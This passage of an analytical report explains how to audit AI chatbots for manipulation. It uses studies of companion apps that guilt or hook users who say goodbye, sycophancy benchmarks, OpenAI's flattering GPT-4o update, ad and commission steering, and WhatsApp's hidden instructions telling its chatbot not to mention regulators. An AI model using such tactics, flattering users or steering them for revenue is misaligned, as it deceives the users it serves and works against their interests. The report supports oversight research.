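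In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered US adults a data protection plan of doubtful value and varied how hard it was to refuse. With plain accept and decline buttons, 11.3% signed up. The share was 25.8% in a mild version that made refusing less prominent and more awkward, and 41.9% in an aggressive version that put further obstacles in front of anyone trying to refuse.

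Because people were randomly assigned to the versions, the plain screen shows roughly what the other groups would have done without the dark patterns. Of every 26 people who signed up in the mild version, about 11 would have done so anyway, and the design accounts for the other 15. An auditor can't identify those 15 people but can conclude that the design caused more than half of the sign-ups in that version, which is a much stronger finding than that the screen contains a dark pattern.

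The aggressive version also made people angry with the company, but the mild one mostly didn't. Less educated people were more susceptible to the mild version, although Shi and colleagues conclude from this and related work that people in every demographic group were highly vulnerable. An audit that checked only the least educated customers would miss many affected people. In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested techniques separately and found that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were especially effective. Researchers have since found the contrast between mild and aggressive designs at the end of chatbot conversations too.

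### How companion apps reply to a goodbye

Many people say goodbye when they end a chat with a companion chatbot. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studies this moment because the user has just said she wants to leave, so anything that keeps her talking works against a known intention. Research on chatbots rarely has such a clear record of what the user wants.

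The researchers first checked how often people say goodbye by searching three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". Goodbyes appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot; 11.5% of 20,810 with Flourish, a wellness companion; and 11.8% of 2,198 with a GPT-4 companion from an earlier study of loneliness. Overall, that is about one conversation in eight, but the share rose with the number of messages and passed half among some of the longest conversations. A company that responds to goodbyes will therefore affect a minority of conversations, and disproportionately those of its most engaged users.

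For the audit, De Freitas and colleagues started 200 new conversations on each of six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user for four messages, then the researchers sent a goodbye and two of them classified the app's reply. Only the apps' side of these conversations was real, although the researchers describe them as 1,200 "real farewells" in the abstract.

PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply to 59% of the goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish gave none. Its owner is a public benefit corporation and sold no paid extras in the app at the time, so it had less to gain from longer sessions. One app isn't enough to establish that the business model was the reason, but it does show that a companion chatbot can reply to goodbyes without manipulating users.

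The figure to use is 37.4%, the average for the first five apps. The first version of the paper reported 43%. The current version doesn't explain the change, and "nearly half" still appears in its closing discussion, apparently left over from the earlier draft. Adding Flourish lowers the average to 31%, and weighting the apps by their number of users would change it again.

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. Most often, the chatbot suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies hinted at something she would miss, implied that the chatbot would suffer without her, or pressed her with questions. Some described physically holding her back, and a few ignored her goodbye. These replies came after only four messages, so the tactics did not depend on a long relationship with the user.

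### What the replies did to people

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults talk for 15 minutes to a GPT-4 chatbot called Jessie. Each participant then sent one of three ready-made goodbyes, and Jessie replied at random with either a friendly goodbye or a manipulative message based on the audit. A button to end the conversation appeared straight away, but participants could keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

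The table gives the averages for each reply. Its last column comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read a single exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | – | 15.9 | 0.23 | 45.6 |
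| Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 97.8 | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Describes holding the user back | 13.4% | 63.3 | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Presses the user to respond | 19.8% | 55.1 | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 43.1 | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Implies the chatbot will suffer | 21.1% | 41.7 | 0.93 | 70.0 |

The researchers did not test the tactic of ignoring the user's goodbye, which appeared in 3.2% of the manipulative replies in the audit. The shares for all the tactics add up to more than 100%, apparently because some replies used two.

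Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the plain goodbye did. The most effective was a curiosity hook, in which Jessie said it had "one more thing" to say before the user left. The paper's claim of "up to 14×" more engagement refers to the messages people sent after this hook. The multiple is so large because most people who got a plain goodbye sent nothing more. In absolute terms, the hook added between three and four messages and about 82 seconds.

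A further experiment compared the hook with a plain goodbye in a nationally representative sample of 1,160 people. Half had talked to Jessie for five minutes and half for fifteen. The hook worked equally well on both groups, so it is unlikely that the result was due to chance or that the tactic depends on first building a bond. The abstract gives a total of 3,300 US adults across the three experiments, but the samples reported in the paper add up to 3,458. About a third of these people read an exchange instead of talking to the chatbot themselves.

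The main weakness is that participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, not because they had any reason to leave, and the instructions asked them to wait for Jessie's reply. Someone who really had to leave might ignore that reply, while someone lonely who had used the app for months might stay much longer. The experiments are therefore good evidence that these replies prolong conversations, but weak evidence about how many minutes they add on a real app.

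### Whether people were glad to stay

A company could reply that users welcome longer use, and that a friend who says "one more thing" as someone is leaving a party does nothing wrong by keeping them there longer.

De Freitas and colleagues anticipated this and asked participants how they had felt on reading Jessie's reply. In the experiment with the representative sample, people expected to enjoy continuing about equally whether or not they saw the hook, averaging around 57 out of 100. The hook raised their curiosity from about 51 to 68. In the first experiment, anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of the five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer. Some were arguing with the chatbot or telling it off. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effect.

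This is stronger evidence against enjoyment as a cause than for curiosity and anger. If a design made conversations more pleasant, expected enjoyment should have gone up, and it didn't. The evidence for curiosity and anger is weaker because the researchers randomised the replies rather than the feelings, and the people who felt most curious also tended to expect the most enjoyment.

Much of the extra engagement consisted of people trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters of them, the user repeated that they wanted to go. About 43% of users replied politely, as if to avoid hurting Jessie's feelings. After a message in which Jessie grabbed the user's arm, one participant offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST".

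The objection is stronger for the curiosity hook, since people who stay to hear something may be glad they did. But Jessie promised "one more thing" to everyone in that group, whether or not there was anything worth hearing. The hook would have kept people in the conversation just as well if the answer were worthless, much as a badge shown on every answer raises trust in the wrong ones too. Settling this would require asking users later whether they regretted staying, which the experiments did not do.

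### The cost to the company

Some manipulative goodbyes probably drive customers away, which gives companies their own reason to stop using them. People who read the reply about holding the user back were far more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others about it, and more of them thought the company deserved to be sued. The needy reply had similar effects.

The researchers detected no increase in people saying they would quit or complain after reading the curiosity hook, compared with a plain reply. Yet the hook kept people longer than any other tactic. Luguri and Strahilevitz found the same contrast on sign-up screens, where the milder design changed many decisions without making people angry. A company that judged its tactics by complaints and cancellations would therefore stop using threats but continue using the hook.

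De Freitas told Karpas in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026) that people are "not very good at detecting" this kind of manipulation. In his own data, though, readers rated the hook as more manipulative than the plain reply, although they did not hold it against the company. A more recent summary in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) adds that people who see manipulative intent become less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity. So noticing the manipulation may offer some protection, at least against this tactic.

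These costs are predictions, since people were rating a fictional app after a single message. Real users with months of conversations stored in an app may complain but stay. A company could check by comparing cancellation rates among users who receive different replies, and a regulator could ask for the results.

### Taxonomies and benchmarks

Auditors can also test parts of a chatbot's design other than how it handles goodbyes. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2026), a US nonprofit, reviewed earlier research on deceptive design and set out a taxonomy of dark patterns that could occur in chatbots, especially those sold for companionship. The patterns range from extracting personal data to coercive ways of charging money. An auditor can use the taxonomy, like a list of trust signals, as a checklist for choosing what to test, but it doesn't measure how often any product uses a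 pattern or how the pattern affects users.

Benchmarks go a step further and measure what models write. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, put 660 prompts to 14 models and had three other models judge the replies. The prompts covered six categories:

- brand bias, or favouring the developer's own products
- user retention, or fostering a sense of friendship with the user
- sycophancy
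- anthropomorphization, or presenting the chatbot as a person
- harmful generation, such as dangerous advice
- sneaking, or changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing it

On average, the models showed the pattern in 48% of replies, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79%, and sycophancy the least common, at 13%. The researchers wrote the prompts to bring out each pattern, so these rates don't show how often the patterns appear in ordinary conversations. All the models are also old by now.

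The 77% figure for user retention needs particular care because the prompts in that category are deliberately written as requests for friendship. In one, a user who has had a terrible day says she has nobody to talk to and could really use a friend. A warm reply may count as a dark pattern under the benchmark's definition, though many people would think a cold one was worse. This differs from the companion app audit, where the pleading messages came after users had asked to leave.

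A second problem is that the judges are language models, which may find more manipulation than people would. Kran and colleagues had three people read 1,680 of the replies and published how often each judge agreed with them. Those figures imply that the human readers found the pattern in about 35% of replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found it in about 31%, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 42% and GPT-4o in 47%. Two of the three judges therefore found the pattern more often than people did, and the headline rate of 48% is close to GPT-4o's, the highest of the three.

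People and judges agreed almost perfectly about harmful generation, but less about sneaking and brand bias. The human readers found sneaking in only about half of the replies, compared with three quarters for GPT-4o, and brand bias in about 14%, compared with a published rate of 29%. Gemini was also more lenient than the other judges about brand bias in Gemini models. An auditor who uses a model as a judge should therefore have people check a sample in every category, and avoid letting a company's model grade itself.

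*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) extended the benchmark to ten categories and nearly 40 newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average rate was about 28% in Chinese and 29% in English. These averages aren't directly comparable with the earlier 48%, because *DarkBench+* added new categories and prompts, left out refusals, and counted a pattern by majority vote of three judges. Models rarely posed as people (2% to 4%), but the rate for user retention was 72% in Chinese and 75% in English. Language made a large difference to some models. Qwen3-235B showed user retention in 87% of its Chinese replies and 96% of its English ones, so testing in one language is not enough for a product sold in several.

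### Longer conversations with newer models

A test needs more than one reply to show a chatbot giving way under pressure. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a test in which a model plays a user over several turns while pursuing a hidden goal. The test covers ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.6, and more than 800 good and bad behaviours. Each behaviour has six scenarios, half with a teenage user and half with an adult, for a total of 48,540 conversations.

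The models showed the good behaviours 68.7% of the time but avoided the bad ones only 53.1% of the time. In emotional conversations, they avoided soliciting continued engagement in 1.7% of cases and avoided terms of endearment in 13.3%. They also gave emotional support without encouraging dependence 20 percentage points less often with teenagers than with adults. In one conversation, a model first gave a user a balanced way to think about a job offer, then told her to turn it down when she pressed for an answer.

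These are the best results available on recent models, and they suggest that the problem persists. But experts thought that 71% of the sampled conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the model, and MIT Media Lab warns that the scores don't show how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use. When a rate is as low as 1.7%, it also matters how the behavior is defined, since offering to keep talking to someone who is upset is different from pleading with someone who wants to sleep. The transcripts are public, so an auditor can check which of the two the benchmark counted.

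The judging is more reliable than DarkBench's in some respects. A panel of outside experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of cases. But the experts often disagreed with each other, and on some behaviours their agreement was little better than chance. A better judge won't help with those behaviours, because the difficulty is deciding what counts as manipulation.

Both kinds of benchmark access models through a developer interface, without the instructions, memory and screens that a company adds to its product. Those instructions can make a well-behaved model plead with users or stop a clingy one from doing so. A benchmark score is therefore a reason to test a product further, but it cannot replace an audit of the product.

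### Noticing is not the same as resisting

Shi and colleagues showed 34 frequent chatbot users, aged 18 to 29, eleven pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same request, but only one contained a dark pattern. The researchers then asked whether either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

Of the 34 participants, 31 noticed the unrequested product recommendations and the simulated sexual intimacy, but only 19 noticed needless padding and 17 noticed excessive flattery. In one scenario, the assistant praised a user for stopping her medication, and one participant found this "heart-warming". Several people said they preferred some manipulative replies even after recognising them, because the replies were comforting or entertaining. Users' approval or disapproval is therefore not enough to establish whether a design is acceptable.

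These recognition rates are probably too high for everyday use. Participants saw the two replies side by side and had to answer a question about manipulation, but real users get neither hint. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot and could flag suspicious messages as they went. The conversations contained scripted dark patterns, but 80% of participants flagged none of them.

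Noticing a tactic did not reliably stop people from following the advice, either. Participants flagged messages in which the chatbot posed as a person more often than any other kind, yet followed 73.3% of the recommendations that came with them. They followed 77% of the recommendations that came with sycophantic messages, which they hardly ever flagged. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who recognized that an assistant was steering their shopping still often picked the promoted product. A company therefore can't defend a design by showing that users knew what it was doing.

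The experiment tested tools that warn users, so it randomly assigned who got a warning but exposed everyone to the dark patterns. These percentages therefore don't measure the effect of the dark patterns. People without warnings followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations, but some of them would have booked the same hotel on neutral advice, and no group got neutral advice to show how many. To measure the effect of steering, researchers have to randomly assign who gets steered and who gets neutral advice.

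### A protocol for testing one decision

An auditor can combine the strengths of these studies in a single experiment on a real product. It takes five steps.

1. Choose one decision that the design might change and that the product can record, such as ending a session, buying something, sharing a phone number or cancelling a subscription.
2. Ask users what they want before they meet the design. In a companion app, this could be when they plan to stop. In a shopping assistant, it could be their budget and what matters most to them.
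3. Assign users at random to the current design or to a plain version that does the same job.
4. Record how many users in each group depart from their stated aim, and by how much.
5. Ask everyone a day or a week later whether they regret what they did, using the same words for both groups.

Suppose 2,000 people who use a companion app in the evening say they want to stop by ten o'clock. Half get a plain goodbye and half get a curiosity hook. The figures below are invented.

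| Per 1,000 users | Plain goodbye | Curiosity hook | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed past ten | 150 | 400 | 250 |
| Stayed past ten and regretted it | 30 | 180 | 150 |
| Stayed past ten without regret | 120 | 220 | 100 |

With the hook, 250 more people stayed past the time they had set. Of that increase, 150 were people who regretted staying and 100 were people who didn't mind, which partly supports the company's defence. If regret had hardly risen, the company could fairly say that users welcomed the longer sessions.

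The comparison should include everyone in each group, not only those who stayed. The people who stay after a plain goodbye are unusually keen, while those who stay after a hook are more numerous and more mixed, so comparing only them would confuse the effect of the design with a difference between the people. An auditor also needs about 750 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in regret from 3% to 6% of users.

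People can have a good reason to depart from their original aim, so a departure doesn't prove manipulation. A shopper with a budget of $100 may be right to spend $120 on shoes that last twice as long. If the company says its design only informs people, the auditor can add a third group who get the same information in plain words. If this group change their minds as often as the people who see the current design, the information probably explains the changes; if they don't, something else in the design does.

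Asking people about their aims can also make them stick to those aims more firmly, which would hide part of the design's effect. Researchers can check for this by not asking some users in each group and comparing their behavior with that of the users who were asked.

Regret is also an incomplete measure, because people can only regret what they know about. Someone who booked the hotel that paid the highest commission may be happy with it. For purchases and other advice, the follow-up should show users what they were not shown, such as an equally good hotel at a lower price, then ask whether they would choose the same way again.

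## Finding out what the system was trained and paid to do

A traveller can't regret a hotel commission she never hears about, and an outside tester may not discover it either. An investigator with legal powers, or an auditor hired by the company, can check the company's records, which should contain the criteria for training the model, the instructions behind the finished product, the test results that led to its launch, and the contracts that set what the company earns when a user follows the assistant's advice.

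The records are worth reading even if nobody at the company set out to influence anyone. A model can learn to flatter people as a by-product of ordinary training, and ordinary product testing can lead the company to choose a design that steers them.

### How approval becomes agreement

A developer starts with a model that has learned to continue text, then trains it on examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

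People can't rate millions of answers by hand, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their ratings. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices. The standard formula is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose raters compare pairs of equally accurate answers and, 60% of the time, pick the one that takes the user's side. By this formula, the reward model learns to score that answer about 0.4 higher.

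Raters preferred the agreeable answer only 60% of the time, but training can amplify this mild preference. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting from its earlier behaviour, and a number called β sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, the best-scoring model multiplies its original odds of giving the agreeable answer by e^(0.4/β). If β is 0.1 and the original odds were even, they rise to more than 50 to 1, so the model gives the agreeable answer about 98% of the time. Real training stops short of this optimum, but it pushes in the same direction.

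Agreement does the most damage when the user is wrong. In those cases, raters' scores depend on whether they value accuracy more than agreement and whether they can recognise the mistake. A rater who can't check a medical claim may well prefer the answer that sounds kinder. This process can produce a flattering assistant even if nobody wants one. On Klenk's indifference view, that assistant could still be manipulative, though whether the law requires intent is a separate question.

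### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at around 500 million.

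The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

Invented scores for two possible answers to a user who is wrong show how this can happen. Each answer's total score is a weighted average of the two signals.

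| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total with thumbs at 20% | Total with thumbs at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the user | 10 | 3 | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| Agrees with the user | 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 6.8 |

Raising the weight on the thumbs signal from small to large makes training favour agreement instead of the correction, even though both signals still measure the same things. An investigator therefore needs the weights as well as the list of signals.

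OpenAI tested the update before launch. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares them with everyone else, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's launch evaluations tested for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users and later said this was "the wrong call".

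The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up would naturally do well on it. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the programmer Simon Willison highlighted OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A useful launch test has to measure something that training did not reward, such as accuracy when the user is mistaken.

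OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish the weights or the A/B results. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback, and pointed to differences that might have caused the flattery. But OpenAI had changed the prompt on the Sunday as a quick remedy, so that change could account for the differences. Outsiders can't determine how much each cause contributed.

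OpenAI's published policy would not have helped them either, because its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune it was concerning that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B results look good.

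### What agreement does to people who ask for advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models take the user's side and how this affects people. The researchers put 11,587 queries to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. Some queries came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The Decoder describes one in which someone asked whether it was all right to have hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable".

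The models endorsed the user's actions in 51% of the Reddit cases where the forum had blamed the user, and in 47% of statements describing harmful acts such as forging a signature. On general requests for advice, their endorsement rate was 48% higher than people's. The headline figure, that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", appears to be the average of these three numbers. It needs careful interpretation because the researchers picked only Reddit cases where people had condemned the user, which made the human rate on those cases zero.

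Three experiments with 2,405 US participants then tested the effect. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table gives the difference the endorsing version made, in points on a seven-point scale.

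| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
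| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship fell by about 10%, and likelihood of returning rose by about 13%. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had been criticised, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been endorsed.

The imagined conflicts come close to directly demonstrating engineered trust. The forum had judged the user to be in the wrong, so by that standard the reply that endorsed the user's actions was worse advice, yet people trusted its source more. Some called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair". Believing that the adviser was an AI lowered people's trust but did not protect them from the effect, so an "AI" label would be a weak remedy.

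The live chat is more realistic but harder to interpret, because nobody knows who was right in those conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. None of the experiments had a neutral version. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval, so they compared endorsement with criticism, and some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. The outcomes are intentions after a single session, and nobody followed up to see who apologised.

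To calculate a likelihood ratio for agreement, an auditor would also need cases where the user was in the right, and the researchers' Reddit sample had none.

### What training for warmth does to accuracy

Sycophancy can also come from trying to make a model friendlier. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style, with the same content as far as possible. They trained five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. They then compared each warm model with its original on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

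The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models' on average. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on general knowledge. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase was below 10 in all four subjects, so 7.4 is the better figure to quote. An increase of 7.4 points is still large, since the original models got 4% to 35% of questions wrong, depending on the task.

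The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and it was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. In the researchers' example, a user who is feeling down says he thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and tells him he is right.

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style. These versions did about as well as the originals or better, with changes in error rates ranging from a 13-point fall to a 3-point rise. The warm models gave shorter answers, but this explained little of the gap in accuracy. The warm models matched their originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8b on the knowledge test. A company that relied on those tests could release a less accurate assistant without knowing it.

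The size of the effect could be quite different in a current product, because all five models are well behind today's best and companies train personas with their own methods and data. A developer can easily repeat the comparison, though, because it has the model from both before and after persona training.

### The case for warmth

Many users want a warm assistant, and some benefit from one. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Feeling heard was an important reason. A regulator who treated every friendly phrase as a defect would take something valuable away from these users.

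Making someone feel heard doesn't require agreeing with them. In the experiment where Cheng and colleagues varied tone, a warm reply and a machine-like reply had about the same effect on people's judgement of the conflict. Their judgement depended instead on whether the reply endorsed their behaviour. This suggests a company could keep the friendly manner and drop the undeserved endorsement.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models for a warm style also changed what they said. It would therefore be reasonable to ask a company that defends its persona for error rates before and after persona training, including on questions from users who are sad or mistaken. It would also be reasonable to ask for evidence that the persona benefits users, such as by reducing their loneliness a month later. Users' ratings of the conversation are not enough, because participants in Cheng and colleagues'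 study rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality.

### How revenue gives an assistant a reason to steer

Flattery at least aims to please the user. Advertising and commissions give a company a reason to serve someone else.

Suppose a travel assistant can recommend one of two hotels. The first suits the user and pays the assistant's company $10 per booking, and there is a 40% chance she will book it. The second pays $30 but suits her less well, so there is only a 20% chance she will book it. On average, the first recommendation earns the company $4 and the second earns $6. If the company runs A/B tests and keeps whichever version earns more, the assistant will end up recommending the second hotel, possibly without anyone having discussed the user's interests. This kind of steering, which the FTC addressed in a 2026 proposal, can happen without a visible advertisement.

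Engagement targets work less directly. An assistant with advertisements can show more of them in longer conversations, and a subscription business earns more from users who feel attached to the product. Either way, the company has a reason to use curiosity hooks and to avoid telling users things they won't like.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how the company tries to keep advertising separate from answers. OpenAI began showing ads on 9 February 2026 to logged-in US adults on its free tier and its cheap Go tier. By August it had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. It selects ads by matching them to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past responses to ads. It labels each ad as sponsored and places it apart from the answer. Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks, and OpenAI does not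 allow ads near topics such as health or politics. The company states that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), the advertising business reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks.

If OpenAI keeps to this design, it avoids the problem in the hotel example, because payment affects only the box beside the answer. The evidence it has offered is weaker than the design. In March it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and low rates of people dismissing the advertisements. But if users can't tell when an answer has been influenced, their trust would stay steady even if the answers were biased. A better test would compare answers to the same questions with advertising on and off, and check whether advertisers' products appear more often when it is on.

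People seem wary of advertising inside answers. In a survey of 48 people reported in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 64.6% called it unacceptable and 4.2% acceptable. The sample is too small for precise percentages, and people who object to such ads might not notice them.

### Whether people notice a sponsored answer

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, used a randomised comparison to measure steering. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a Kindle title from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. The chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who weren't steered would pick one about 20% of the time.

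| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but neutrally described | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

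The large effect came from active persuasion. Moving from a search page to a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first made little difference. In the plain persuasion group, only 22.3% of participants reported noticing any bias, though those who did could usually say which books the chatbot had promoted.

The labels' effect was disappointing, but the experiment doesn't prove they are useless. The difference of 5.7 points was not statistically significant, and the published margins of error are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 12 points to no reduction. Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, so a company that wanted to sell as much as possible might not hide it.

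Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead. About a third kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. When the researchers revealed which books had been sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in each persuasion group, compared with about one point in the search group. Most people did not change their choice, but this is limited reassurance because the sponsored books were selected at random and so were no worse than the others on average. A company that earns commissions has most reason to promote products that people would not otherwise choose.

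Experiments with airline tickets address that weakness. *Just Ask for a Table* describes earlier work by Wu and colleagues, in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the operator, the company that deploys the model, gently nudged them towards it. The new paper repeated the test on ten open models and two from OpenAI, with 100 trials per model in each experiment, and closely reproduced the main estimate. It also found that a short request for a comparison table defeated the sponsored recommendation in the twelve models. This defence only helps users who think to ask, and few of Salvi and colleagues' participants suspected anything.

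### Hidden instructions in WhatsApp's help pages

An operator can also steer by telling an assistant what to leave out. In October 2026 WIRED reported on text that Redact, which sells data-deletion software, had found in the code of WhatsApp's help pages. Dan Saltman (2026) writes in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* that Redact searched 545 pages and found 102 blocks of text on 80 of them that never appeared on screen.

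One block concerned people who could not delete their account because they had lost their phone or number. WhatsApp instructed the assistant to tell them about the waiting period, which could last up to a year in the US, and added, "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." Once a user mentioned a lawyer or a court, another block barred the assistant from citing privacy laws such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, even if the user had brought them up. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) points out that WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe includes users' right to complain to a regulator.

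WhatsApp told WIRED that the text was meant for its support chatbot and had appeared in the pages because of a bug it had since fixed. It said it wanted the chatbot to give the best advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". That is a fair reason for the instruction about lawyers, since a chatbot that misread the GDPR could do real harm. It only weakly supports the other instruction, because giving someone the name of a complaints office is not legal advice, and WhatsApp does so in its own policy.

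Most of the blocks were harmless, and at least one protected users by ruling out advice to enter a false age. Redact has a commercial interest in stories about accounts that are hard to delete, but others can check its finding against the Internet Archive's copies of the delete-account page with and without the text. The more serious gap is that Redact read the instructions but not the chatbot's answers, so nobody outside the company that runs the chatbot knows whether it followed them. WhatsApp had removed the text from the public pages by 18 October, but it described the bug only as the text being visible to the public, so the chatbot may still receive the instructions.

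Someone with access to the chatbot could test the instruction's effect in an afternoon by posing as a locked-out European user a few hundred times, with and without the instruction, and counting how many answers mention the regulator in each case.

### What to ask the company for

These cases suggest five kinds of record to request. Each request should cover dated versions, because OpenAI changed its system prompt overnight and WhatsApp's text disappeared within days of being discovered.

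| Record | What to look for | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward criteria: every signal, its weight, and the guidelines for raters | Whether approval, session length or sales raise the score | Test answers to users who are wrong, before and after each change |
| System prompts, and any other text the product adds to a conversation | Orders to promote, withhold or prolong | Run the product with and without the instruction |
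| Launch metrics, and the record of the decision | Whether anything except popularity could have stopped the launch | Look for objections from testers and how managers answered them |
| A/B test results for all versions, including rejected ones | Whether the winner gained usage while losing accuracy or causing regret | Reanalyse the data for the users most at risk |
| Revenue terms: commissions, advertising rates and staff bonuses | Which answers earn the company more | Change the payment and see whether the ranking changes |

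The rejected versions are easy to forget. If a company tested a plain goodbye and a pleading one, and chose the pleading one because it made sessions a minute longer, the record shows both the alternative and why the company rejected it. Klenk's account requires this comparison.

A missing record can also be informative. OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy evaluation turned out to matter more than the evaluations it had. But some gaps have an innocent explanation. For example, a small company that rents its model from a large developer may never have seen the reward criteria, in which case the investigator has to ask the developer or rely on tests of the product.

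### A duty of loyalty

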